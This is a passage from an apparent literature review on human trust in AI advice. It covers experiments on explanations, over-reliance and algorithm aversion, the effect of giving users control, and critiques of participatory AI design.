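An AI can also make people think by turning its explanation into a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether arguments about divisive topics were logically sound. One argument claimed that violent video games cause aggression because one player had stabbed another. The AI could explain the flaw, or ask whether one aggressive player means that everyone who plays such games will be aggressive. People recognised flawed arguments better with questions than with explanations or no help. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* reports that half of people accepted the video game argument when it was presented as a statement, while 70% spotted the flaw when they saw the question.

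The AI in this experiment was always right, so the study shows that questions can help people reason but not that they reduce over-reliance. Questions might protect people from an AI's mistakes by making them work out the answer themselves. They might also lead people to see a flaw in a sound argument, because a question such as "Does this really follow?" suggests that it doesn't. Researchers could test both possibilities by having the AI ask misleading questions as well as helpful ones.

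*Trust by Design* (2026) presents a chatbot that asks people questions about their own answers and refuses to give advice. The pilot compares groups that have this dialogue to a group that doesn't, using questionnaires about social and emotional skills and people's experience of the system. Because the chatbot gives no advice, users can't over-rely on its advice, but the pilot also can't show whether they would handle advice better.

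### Conversations about explanations

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested the question bank more directly. They used it to choose five explanation techniques that together answer six types of question. They then asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

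One group got no explanations. A second could open the five explanation techniques on a dashboard. A third used a chatbot with buttons for the same techniques, and a fourth used a version of the chatbot that also asked them to check the reasons for their first decision. The fifth group typed questions to a language model, which chose a technique and put the results into words. In the table, RAIR again shows how often people corrected a wrong decision after getting right advice, and RSR shows how often they kept a right decision despite wrong advice.

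| | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Chatbot with buttons | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot that checks the user's reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language model | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 minutes |

All four kinds of explanation significantly reduced how often people kept a right answer. With the language model, people kept only about one in nine of their right answers. Only the chatbot with buttons significantly increased the share of wrong answers that people corrected. The differences in final accuracy could be due to chance.

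The two ratios show why such large changes in behaviour had so little effect on accuracy. Let a be the number of cases in which a person is first wrong and the AI is right, and b the number in which the person is first right and the AI is wrong. Compared with no explanations, the language model gains about 0.13a correct answers and loses about 0.46b. It therefore helps only if

0.13a > 0.46b, or a > 3.5b

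The chatbot with buttons needs a to be only about 1.4 times b. These figures are rough because the ratios are averages over people, but they show that a persuasive interface needs an AI that corrects people far more often than it misleads them.

The group with the language model was also significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which features most influenced the AI's predictions. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. They added this group after planning the main study, so its results need repeating. The results still raise a concern about the system Vlases and Morrison propose, which works in much the same way. An explanation may answer people's questions but also make them more willing to accept a wrong prediction.

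The version that checked users' reasons didn't help them keep right answers either. This is disappointing because it combined two common recommendations, answering the user's questions and prompting the user to think.

### Explanations that make advice cheap to check

Explanations have worked better when they make the AI's mistakes easy to see. In the experiments by Vasconcelos et al., 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI that suggested an exit. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. For example, a person can see where a highlighted path runs through a wall. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more by being right.

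Vasconcelos et al. explain this as a comparison of costs and benefits. In a simple version, if a check always finds an error, it is worth making when

chance that the AI is wrong × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

If a missed error wastes ten minutes of a user's time and the AI is wrong one time in five, a check saves two minutes on average, so a 20-second check is worth making but a three-minute check is not. If the AI improves until it is wrong one time in 100, a check saves only six seconds, and even the 20-second check is no longer worth making. People may therefore stop checking a very good AI for sensible reasons, and miss its rare errors. A much longer check is worthwhile when a missed error could kill a patient.

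This helps account for why explanations failed in the skin and loan experiments. Someone who sees a path cross a wall knows that the path is wrong. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border can't easily tell whether the border is irregular enough to matter, though a dermatologist may be able to. In the loan task, people couldn't determine from the screen whether an applicant would repay. People may treat an explanation they can't check only as a sign that the AI is competent. Vasconcelos et al. cite an experiment in which explanations with no real information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones.

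Links to evidence don't always make checking easy enough to reduce reliance on a model. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks a language model's answers about research papers into claims and matches them with evidence. Twenty-six people did a writing task with this interface and with an ordinary one. They trusted the model less when they could see the evidence (d = 0.44), but did not rely on it significantly less. One possible reason is that learning the interface left them less time and energy to edit the text. Sources did reduce reliance on wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, perhaps because changing one factual answer takes less effort than rewriting a passage.

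The evidence so far favours explanations that look different when the AI is wrong, provided users know enough to notice the difference and have time to act on it. Friction may help by giving people a first answer to compare with the AI's, but it doesn't let them check an explanation that they otherwise couldn't.

### How well people and AI do together

People working with AI could perform better than they do now. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g is the difference in performance measured in standard deviations), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

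*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis, found a similar pattern in newer work. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), so the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The margins of error for this figure and the earlier negative one overlap, so the difference doesn't show that combinations have become worse.

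The shortfall is indirect evidence of poor calibration. Someone who always knew when to follow an AI would score at least as well as the person or the AI alone, because they would keep their own right answers and accept the AI's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also found that combinations tended to lose performance when making decisions and did better when creating content. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference overall.

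These averages poorly predict the effect of any single design. In *AutoAnalysis*, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies. An average effect near zero for explanations could combine some that make errors obvious with others that only make the AI more persuasive.

### The missing comparison

Few of these experiments tested anything that users had helped to design.

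| Experiment | People tested | Where the design came from |
|---|---|---|
| Naiseh and colleagues | 41 medical practitioners | Researchers' mock-up, modelled on tools the practitioners knew |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people and 153 physicians | Researchers' choice of common explanation techniques |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | An existing technique that the researchers adapted |
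| Ventura and colleagues | 418 members of the UK public | An earlier research interface |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 online workers | Research on preventing medical errors |
| He and colleagues | 306 lay people | Researchers' choice of techniques, based on the XAI Question Bank |

Some experiments use design practices from user-centred research without involving users in the design. For *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) followed practices from Liao and colleagues when they wrote the scenario for a study of 196 people. The study compared accuracy figures alone with the same figures plus a visual explanation. It could show whether the visual explanation helps, but not whether the design practices do.

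No published experiment appears to have compared a co-designed interface with one designed without users and measured how people respond to right and wrong advice. The plans for the C-XAI evaluation came closest, but it reported no such comparison. Claims that co-design produces better calibrated trust therefore depend on an untested assumption.

The existing experiments may also be a poor guide to how people work with real tools. Many use paid online participants, some of whom make little effort. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. In the loan study, people with the language model spent nearly three times as long as those without explanations, so tiredness may have contributed to their over-reliance. Most sessions last an hour or less, while a pharmacist may use the same tool for years and either learn its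 faults or stop looking for them. Participants given a simple choice also can't accept part of a recommendation, as many clinicians did in the sepsis study. In the skin experiments, even the physicians saw only a photograph and couldn't examine or question the patient.

To compare the methods directly, researchers would give design teams the same AI model, budget and time, and have only some of them work with users. New users would then try all the interfaces on the same cases. To detect a fall in over-reliance from 64% to 48%, the difference Buçinca and colleagues found, researchers would need about 150 people in each group if each person received one piece of wrong advice.

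The number of design teams matters even more. If one team works with users and another doesn't, the better interface may just have had the better designer, no matter how many participants test it. Researchers would need several teams working with users and several working without them, which is expensive and may be why nobody seems to have done it. A cheaper start would be to have the same designers produce one version before a workshop and another after it, while a control group of designers revises its first version without meeting users. If both groups' second versions improved calibration equally, the improvement would be due to the extra time rather than the workshop.

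## Experiments on whether taking part changes a person's trust

Taking part in a design workshop may change people's trust in a system even if the workshop doesn't improve the design. In several experiments, researchers gave people a small say in what an algorithm does and recorded whether they then chose to use it. Having a say usually made people more likely to use the algorithm, but researchers have rarely tested whether it also made them better at spotting the algorithm's mistakes.

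### Forecasts that people may adjust

The best-known evidence comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). Participants used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to forecast the student's percentile rank on a maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model could make the forecasts for them, and they knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

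Before forecasting anything, most participants had to choose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for all 20 students. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third group could overrule any 10 of the 20. A second experiment tested tighter limits.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task, forecasting hourly bike rentals. Some participants could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes.

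| Experiment | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles), 73% (any 10 forecasts) |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | 47% | 71% (by up to 10), 71% (by up to 5), 68% (by up to 2) |
| Bohlen and colleagues, online | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 bikes) |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could change its output by two percentiles as when they could change it by ten, even though a two-percentile change can remove only about a ninth of the model's typical error. People seem to care much more about having some control than about how much they have.

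In these experiments, people did better to rely more on the model. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who used their own forecasts were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles, while those who relied entirely on the model were off by 18.2. Refusing the model was therefore under-reliance, and giving people a little control reduced it.

The third experiment also tested whether the effect lasts after people have seen the model err. In a first round of ten forecasts, some participants could adjust the model and others couldn't. All participants then learned how far off the forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to rely entirely on the model in the second round, compared with 12% of the others. They also thought more highly of the model relative to themselves. Part of this difference may have come from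 feedback, because the people who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts of their own and never learned how badly they would have done.

### More use without better judgement

Calibrated trust requires people to change the right forecasts in the right direction. In the second round of the third experiment, people who chose limited adjustment moved the model's forecasts by 5.0 percentiles on average. If every move had been towards the truth, their average error would have been about 13 percentiles. It was 17.9, which could differ from the model's 18.2 by chance. If p is the share of moves in the right direction, and no move overshoots the truth, then

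18.2 − 5.0 × (2p − 1) = 17.9, so p = 0.53

This rough estimate suggests that the adjustments were little better than chance. People who chose to adjust without limits had an average error of about 20 percentiles, which was worse than the model's. Having control improved people's results because they became more willing to use the model, which forecast better than they did, rather than because they learned when to doubt it.

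Persuading people to use a model by giving them control could do harm when they forecast better than the model. If control raised the share of people who use the model from 47% to 70%, and their adjustments cancelled out, more people would end up with less accurate forecasts.

| Average error of people's own forecasts | Average error when 47% use the model | Average error when 70% use the model |
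|---|---|---|
| 24.5 percentiles | 21.2 | 19.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 13.5 | 15.3 |

In one of Dietvorst and colleagues' additional experiments, letting people adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%. It also raised the share who chose the forecasts of another participant, a non-expert, from 21% to 41%. This gives some cause for concern, because control seems to make advice more acceptable whatever its source. Experts might still refuse a model that they know to be worse than they are, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people may not use a much less accurate algorithm.

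A 2024 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova provides stronger evidence of over-reliance. People were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations when they could monitor and adjust them, but their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. They were also less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where intervening would have helped most.

The bike experiment is slightly more encouraging. Of its 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Some may have recognised the model's errors, but others could have beaten it by luck, since each person made only 20 forecasts. As a group, people who could change the predictions freely were off by 100 bikes, compared with about 80 for the model.

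Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants charts of how the weather and time of day affected the model's predictions. Of those who saw the charts, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving people control made them more willing to use the model than showing them the charts did, but the experiment didn't test whether either helped them recognise a bad prediction.

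### A say in how the algorithm works

People in a design workshop usually influence how a system is built, not its individual results. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared these two kinds of influence. Outcome control means changing or overruling a prediction, as in the experiments above. Process control means helping decide how developers train the model, by choosing the type of algorithm or the facts it uses.

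Choosing the algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing the facts it used did not. Having both process and outcome control worked no better than having either one. Cheng and Chouldechova only partly reproduced the earlier benefit of outcome control, so the size of that benefit may depend on the task and who takes part.

The most useful thing users can bring to a design is often their knowledge of which facts matter. A nurse who points out that a triage tool ignores heart drugs may make it much safer, whether or not she becomes more willing to use it. A team that judged participation by willingness to use the tool could undervalue her contribution.

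People can also draw on real knowledge when they choose between models. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), forecasters who can choose their model tend to be more satisfied and to adjust its output less afterwards. They don't always pick the best model, but they often avoid the worst, which gives them a sound reason to trust the one they keep.

Other experiments have tested whether giving people control makes an algorithm seem fair. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, had groups in a laboratory use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the algorithm's standards of fairness didn't by itself make the division seem fairer, and explaining the result had mixed effects. Letting the group change the division did make it seem fairer, partly because people who tried to improve it discovered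 that any division has limits.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports that people considered a procedure fairer when they could contest its decisions, but human oversight had no detectable effect. A procedure can seem fair and still produce wrong predictions, so neither result shows that people's trust was accurate.

### Controls that do nothing

In a 2018 study, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed, some of which worked and some of which had random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed wasn't what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

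A fake control on an AI tool could plausibly raise trust as well as satisfaction, though the two are different. For example, a hospital might give its triage tool a "caution" slider that does nothing. A nurse who sets it to "high" may check the ranking less because she thinks the setting has made the tool more cautious. When the tool makes a mistake, she may think she chose the wrong setting.

Even features that work can raise trust simply by being present. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) held workshops in which 42 user-experience practitioners tried to redesign Netflix's mobile app with generative AI. Experienced practitioners worried about invented facts and missing sources, but some junior ones found the AI's answers persuasive and saw no need to check them.

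The researchers then built a prototype that checks an answer against a company's documents, the web and other AI models' answers, and ranks answers by the checks they pass. They recruited twenty practitioners separately, through advertisements, to use existing AI tools and then the prototype. The practitioners' average trust score, on a scale from −5 to 5, rose from −0.1 to 3.65.

Every tester used the existing tools first, so practice may explain some of the increase. Testers had to pick a problem with Netflix's interface, a task with no agreed right answer, and nobody counted how often they accepted false statements. One tester said she trusted the tool partly because it had checks built in. Another became more confident because the final judgements matched her own. Neither reason is evidence that an answer is right, and several AI models can repeat the same error if they learned from the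 same sources.

Because the testers had not taken part in the workshops, the increase also can't show that taking part changes trust. It is evidence for the indirect route, in which users' complaints lead to a design that other people trust more.

### A food charity's algorithm

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), the most ambitious study of the direct route, had participants build the algorithm. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose which organisation received each donation, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

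Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations took part, and 23 participants began the process. It had several steps:

1. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, based on facts such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last delivery. A machine learning model learned that person's priorities from the answers.
2. Those who continued wrote their own scoring rules, such as more points for poorer areas.
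3. They compared the two models on new questions and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the machine learning model and five chose their own rules.
4. For each donation, every person's model ranked all the eligible organisations. With 100 organisations, a first place earned 99 points and a last place earned none.
5. The algorithm added up the points, giving some groups more weight, and showed staff the top 12 organisations.

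On average, participants gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Under its decisions, the half of the organisations that received least would have had about 20% of the donations, compared with 5% under the staff's decisions. Typical journeys would also have been slightly shorter.

In interviews, participants said that including several groups made both the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight came to see the charity more favourably, some because they now knew how hard its decisions were. Participants gave very different reasons for their greater trust.

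One volunteer, who had doubted that an algorithm could help, said that he "wholeheartedly" trusted it after seeing how his own models were made and how they performed. His trust had some basis, because his machine learning model predicted 90% of his new answers. But the final algorithm combined 23 models, and each volunteer's model had only about 3% of the votes, so a close match between his own model and his views was weak evidence that the final algorithm would work well.

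A donor considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. This may be reasonable, since honest and careful developers are more likely to build a good system, but he would probably have trusted a flawed algorithm from the same people just as much.

One volunteer's reaction came closest to calibration, because her trust changed in response to specific information and by different amounts for the charity and its algorithm. She found that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, and she trusted the charity less as a result. She still considered the algorithm fair but wanted a person to make the final decision, partly because she couldn't tell how carefully others had built their models.

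Lee and colleagues describe the project as a first evaluation with a small group who could give detailed feedback. They compared the algorithm with the staff's past decisions, but they had no control group of similar people who took no part in building it. The increase in trust could therefore come from a year of friendly contact with the researchers. Participants had also volunteered for the study, and eight of the 23 left before the end.

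A control group alone would not have been enough to measure calibration. Nobody can say for certain which food pantry deserves a donation, so researchers can't score most of the algorithm's recommendations as right or wrong. They could still score factual mistakes, such as sending food to a pantry that has closed. *WeBuildAI* describes plans to study people's behaviour once the charity was using the system.

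Participation may also influence people who didn't take part. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a fashion company, in which staff decided how many items to send to each shop. They were less averse to advice from a model they couldn't interpret than from one they could. The researcher Kate Kellogg and her colleagues attributed this partly to the staff knowing that respected peers had helped to develop and test the model. A colleague's approval is useful evidence of a tool's overall quality, but it doesn't help people recognise when the tool is wrong.

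### Which explanation fits

The theories described earlier attribute a change in trust to learning, a fair hearing or attachment to one's own work. In the first two experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose the adjustable model before making any forecasts, so they had nothing yet to learn from or become attached to. The appeal of having a say fits their choice best, although theories of fair procedure were not meant to explain decisions like forecasting a stranger's test score.

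Either attachment or learning from feedback could explain why people in the third experiment thought more highly of a model after adjusting it. None of the theories easily explains why choosing an algorithm made people more willing to use it but changing its inputs didn't. The fake settings are clearer evidence against learning as the explanation, because they gave people nothing true to learn. In the food charity, all three causes probably contributed.

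Together, the experiments support the claim that having a say can raise people's trust even when they learn nothing from taking part. They provide hardly any evidence on whether learning during participation improves calibration, because they weren't designed to test that.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how people respond to correct and incorrect advice after taking part in a system's design. Experiments without participation have measured both responses. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, members of the public and people from the US military academy at West Point identified aircraft with advice. Rejecting correct advice was the more common error in both groups, at a rate of about 45%.

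To separate the causes, researchers could randomly assign nurses to one of four sessions of equal length. All the nurses would then use the same triage tool on the same new cases, and the researchers would know which cases the tool gets wrong.

| Session | What the nurses do | Expected result if this changes trust |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Watch someone use the tool | Baseline |
| Hearing | Give their opinions to designers who listen and reply | They follow more right and more wrong advice |
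| Making | Assemble the tool's screen from ready-made parts | They follow more right and more wrong advice |
| Learning | Explain the tool's advice in sample cases, then find out where it was wrong | They follow less wrong advice and about as much right advice |

Everyone has to end up with the same screen, or differences in design could explain the results. The nurses in the making session would therefore follow instructions, like the people who assembled storage boxes in the IKEA experiment. Those in the hearing session would know that their opinions came too late to change the design, as in Lind's experiment, so the researchers wouldn't need to deceive anyone.

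Each nurse might then judge 40 patients, with the tool's advice right for 30 and wrong for 10. Nurses would record their answer before and after seeing the advice. Five of the errors would resemble those in the learning session and five would be new. If the nurses from that session caught only the familiar errors, they would have learned a list of faults, but if they caught both kinds, they would have become better judges of the tool's advice. A second test a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

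Such a study would be large. Suppose that nurses in the demonstration group follow 50% of the wrong advice, that the researchers want to detect a fall to 40%, and that individual rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. They would need about 98 nurses per group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the nurses attend in groups of six and their results within each group correlate at 0.1, the number rises to

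98 × (1 + 5 × 0.1) = 147

Four groups would then require nearly 600 nurses and about 100 sessions.

Researchers could answer part of the question with a much cheaper experiment. They could repeat the test-score task with two models, one off by an average of 17.5 percentiles and the other by 35, and tell participants these figures. People's own forecasts would usually be more accurate than the second model's. If being able to adjust the forecasts made people equally keen to use both models, this control would be reducing under-reliance on the good model and increasing over-reliance on the bad one.

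## Case reports and reviews on the limits of stakeholder involvement

In most of the experiments on control, people could change a forecast, a model or a set of rules. Design projects often give them much less control. Reviews of these projects describe what users get to change, and case reports describe how they used that opportunity. Neither usually measures how often people follow correct and incorrect advice, but both are relevant to calibration because users can't correct a cause of misplaced trust if it lies in a part of the system that designers won't let them change.

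### What users get to change

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems, and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them.

| Question | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Could participants influence the interface? | 80 |
| Could they influence the model, such as its features or decision thresholds? | 8 |
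| Did the project involve them in order to shape the system's scope and purpose? | 8 |
| Could they rule out using AI? | 0 |
| Did project leads choose the participants? | 74 |
| Did the same people take part more than once? | 18 |
| Did community members take part from start to finish? | 3 |

A decision threshold is the score at which a tool raises an alarm. Nurses may stop responding to a tool because it raises too many false alarms, the main cause of disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described. They may then need a higher threshold, which clearer explanations of each alarm won't provide. In 72 of the 80 projects, participants would have had no say in setting the threshold.

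The zero for ruling out AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because Delgado and colleagues looked for papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants decided against AI would probably never have produced one. But the interviews support the same finding, as interviewees reported that they could often discuss with stakeholders how to deploy AI, but not whether to deploy it.

The interviewees blamed deadlines, funding and management targets. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token session can exploit participants or take the place of a better one. For calibrating trust, two hours may be enough to discover that people misread a confidence label, but it is unlikely to teach anyone where a model fails.

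Many projects also used stand-ins for the people they wanted to learn from. Teachers represented children, and actors trained to play patients helped designers of a health counselling bot explore what caregivers might need. In other projects, user experience specialists dealt with participants on behalf of the engineers. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies such go-betweens and calls them "participation brokers". They can explain technical choices to participants, but they can also filter what engineers hear. For example, if a nurse mentions that a triage tool ignores heart drugs, a broker might record a request for a clearer label and never tell the person who could add the drugs to the model.

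Katie Shilton's team at the University of Maryland conducted a broader review, searching research papers and YouTube videos for participatory AI projects around the world, according to *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026), a news item from the university's computing institute, UMIACS. Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, report what appears to be the same search, which covered 95 projects. They looked for variety and stopped when new projects no longer added a new region, theory or method, so their collection can't show how common any practice is.

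Some of the 95 projects that Magana Arango and Shilton reviewed show that users can contribute to technical work. In Project Sepsis, clinicians evaluated how accurately a model identified known sepsis cases, and the developers tuned it in response. Participants in a food charity's project built their own models. But only 57 of the 95 projects described their methods in enough detail for the reviewers to match them to stages of AI development.

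Magana Arango and Shilton call the relationship between participation and trustworthy AI "complex and unproven". They expect people who take part to learn about a system's risks and performance, but warn that the resulting trust may spread to others only indirectly. For example, a hospital that trains 12 nurses through a workshop would still have to help its other 200 nurses learn about the system.

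### Five Scandinavian cases

Elmqvist and colleagues describe five projects in more detail. They chose projects that at least one of them already knew. They used the projects to illustrate their ideas about participatory AI, not to test those ideas.

| Project | What participants influenced | What limited their influence |
|---|---|---|
| Language teaching in schools | Teachers helped design classroom tools, and students labelled literary texts to train a language model | Teachers had little time, and the close partnership was with one school |
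| Creative work | Designers showed that AI ideas helped in early brainstorming but were unwelcome later | Developers had adapted the underlying models with little input from creative workers |
| Wikipedia editing | The tool suggests where to edit but doesn't edit | Only five editors tested it |
| Weather forecasts for farmers | Farmers influenced the look of the maps, and one joined the company's advisory board | The company owns the weather stations and their data |
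| Quality checks at LEGO | Workers chose the type of display | Researchers chose the AI methods |

Wikinsert is a browser extension that helps Wikipedia editors connect and update articles. It estimates how relevant each sentence in an article is to another topic and colours the most relevant ones red. An editor can then add a link, rewrite the sentence or ignore the suggestion.

Elmqvist and colleagues report that the designers could have aimed for automation, but that discussions with the community led them to a tool that leaves every edit to a person. Editors also helped define what counted as a good suggestion. Leaving edits to people is a bigger decision than most participants get to make, because it settles how much the AI does. However, Wikimedia's AI strategy already favoured supporting volunteers over replacing them, so the designers might have made the same decision without the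 discussions.

Rejecting automation means a person can stop the AI's mistakes from reaching the encyclopedia, but only if that person notices them. The five editors who tested Wikinsert combined its suggestions with their own search strategies. They had also worked on AI for Wikipedia, so they were probably more alert to its errors than most volunteers. Elmqvist and colleagues give no figures for how often the editors accepted poor suggestions or overlooked good places for a link because the tool hadn't coloured them. The second error is easy to make because editors have little reason to read the rest of a page when a few sentences are bright red.

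At LEGO, quality workers measure pieces to detect production errors. Researchers learned from workplace visits, interviews and workshops that many measuring errors involved nearly symmetrical pieces. They then demonstrated several ways to guide the measurements, including augmented-reality glasses. The workers rejected the glasses and preferred ordinary displays. After further experiments, the team built a display into the worktable. When a worker puts down a piece, the AI identifies it and its orientation, and arrows show where to measure.

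The workers' choice may have made the AI more accurate as well as easier to work with, because the researchers found that the AI had much more trouble recognising pieces in someone's hand than pieces lying still on a table. The workers also influenced the model indirectly, in a way that a count of who chose the algorithm would miss. They had identified the problem of near-symmetry, so the researchers generated extra training images of the nearly symmetrical pieces.

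The table display could still encourage over-reliance. Elmqvist and colleagues say that workers would never learn to distinguish thousands of similar pieces, and that the tool saves them from consulting manuals and supervisors. If the AI mistakes one piece for another, the arrows may point to the wrong place. The worker is unlikely to notice and may no longer have the habit of checking the manual. The researchers did not follow the workers over time, so we don't know how often this would happen. The display could prompt workers to check the manual when the AI's confidence is low, which would keep most of the time savings and some of the protection against errors.

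### The main criticisms and possible replies

An organisation can invite people to take part in a decision to make it look fair, without letting them influence it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They note that designers have used participatory methods when expecting public resistance to a product, and they describe city planning workshops that officials require but whose results experts ignore. A hospital could do much the same by holding a workshop on a triage tool after signing the contract. The experiments on control suggest that nurses might trust the tool more anyway, so participation-washing could worsen calibration.

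Sloane and colleagues propose changing how designers involve people rather than ending the practice. They want developers to treat users' contributions as work that requires consent and pay, to design each consultation for its setting, and to commit to long partnerships if they claim to pursue justice. They also propose a public database of failed participation. A simpler safeguard would be to publish what participants asked for and what the designers did about each request. This would make an empty consultation easy to recognise, though it wouldn't prove that the tool was good.

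Unequal power is a problem even when nobody intends to deceive. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, compare some participatory projects with British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and so appeared participatory. They also object to hidden labour, since researchers often leave online workers out when they publish their results. More than 49,000 such workers in 167 countries helped check the roughly 14 million images in ImageNet, a dataset for training image recognition. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, add that participatory design can reinforce power imbalances despite good intentions.

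Paying people answers part of this criticism. For *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. One participant said that community members could attend monthly meetings only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Who can attend affects what designers learn about trust. For example, a nurse who works nights and can't pay for childcare may know best how tired staff use a tool at 3 a.m. But designers can still ignore the people they pay, so Mushkani and colleagues also propose giving communities a veto during development.

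Some of the people an AI system affects are never invited to participate. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed recruitment in 37 AI projects in *RelAItionship Building* and found that researchers usually initiated contact, mostly with people who would use a system's output or who created its data. All five researchers interviewed for the paper relied heavily on personal networks. One regretted leaving out an important group, but said that the approvals and other arrangements needed to include it could have added years to the study.

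Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, study people who influence AI systems and are influenced by them, but have no direct agreement with them. Reddit's volunteer moderators are an example, because AI companies want the discussions they moderate. Moderators made more than 8,000 forums private to protest Reddit's data deals. Ajmani and her co-authors interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They argue that meaningful participation requires information, then consent, then the power to shape the outcome.

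Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that involving stakeholders is difficult at scale. A hospital can't hold a workshop with everyone whose records helped train its triage tool, but it may not need to in order to calibrate nurses' trust. The developers could ask a few of the data workers who labelled the records which labels were guesses, then warn nurses about similar cases. That would help the nurses, but it wouldn't give the data workers the power that Ajmani and colleagues want for them.

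Even people invited to participate may find that the important choices have already been made. In a 2020 paper, Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi discuss software that assigns students to schools according to families' preferences. A family can rank the schools on offer but can't use the ranking to say that none of them is good enough. Research on AI explanations has the same problem. If designers ask nurses to rank three explanations, one will come first even if all three encourage nurses to accept wrong advice.

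Fixed choices let people answer quickly and let researchers compare the answers. Choosing can also lead people to reconsider their priorities. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees found that many participants' priorities changed over a series of comparisons, for example from getting resources near their own home to helping poorer areas. A team can keep these advantages and make the choices less restrictive by adding "none of these" and space for another idea, much as Lee and colleagues did with blank cards. But the team then needs the time and authority to act on what people write.

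### Why general-purpose models are a harder case

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers adapt for many different tasks. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh et al., 2024) describes a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much control communities can have over such a model. Participation works best when designers know whom a system will affect and what it is for. But the same language model might summarise a patient's notes and write a short story. Nurses may want it to stop when it lacks a fact, while novelists want it to invent one. The developer has to choose a default for both groups, and can't consult people about uses that nobody has thought of yet.

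Elmqvist and colleagues estimate that training some of these models costs more than a billion dollars, so a dissatisfied hospital can't train its own. It can change the model's instructions, its reference documents and the interface, but if the model presents guesses too confidently, the nurses may have to wait for the developer to fix the problem.

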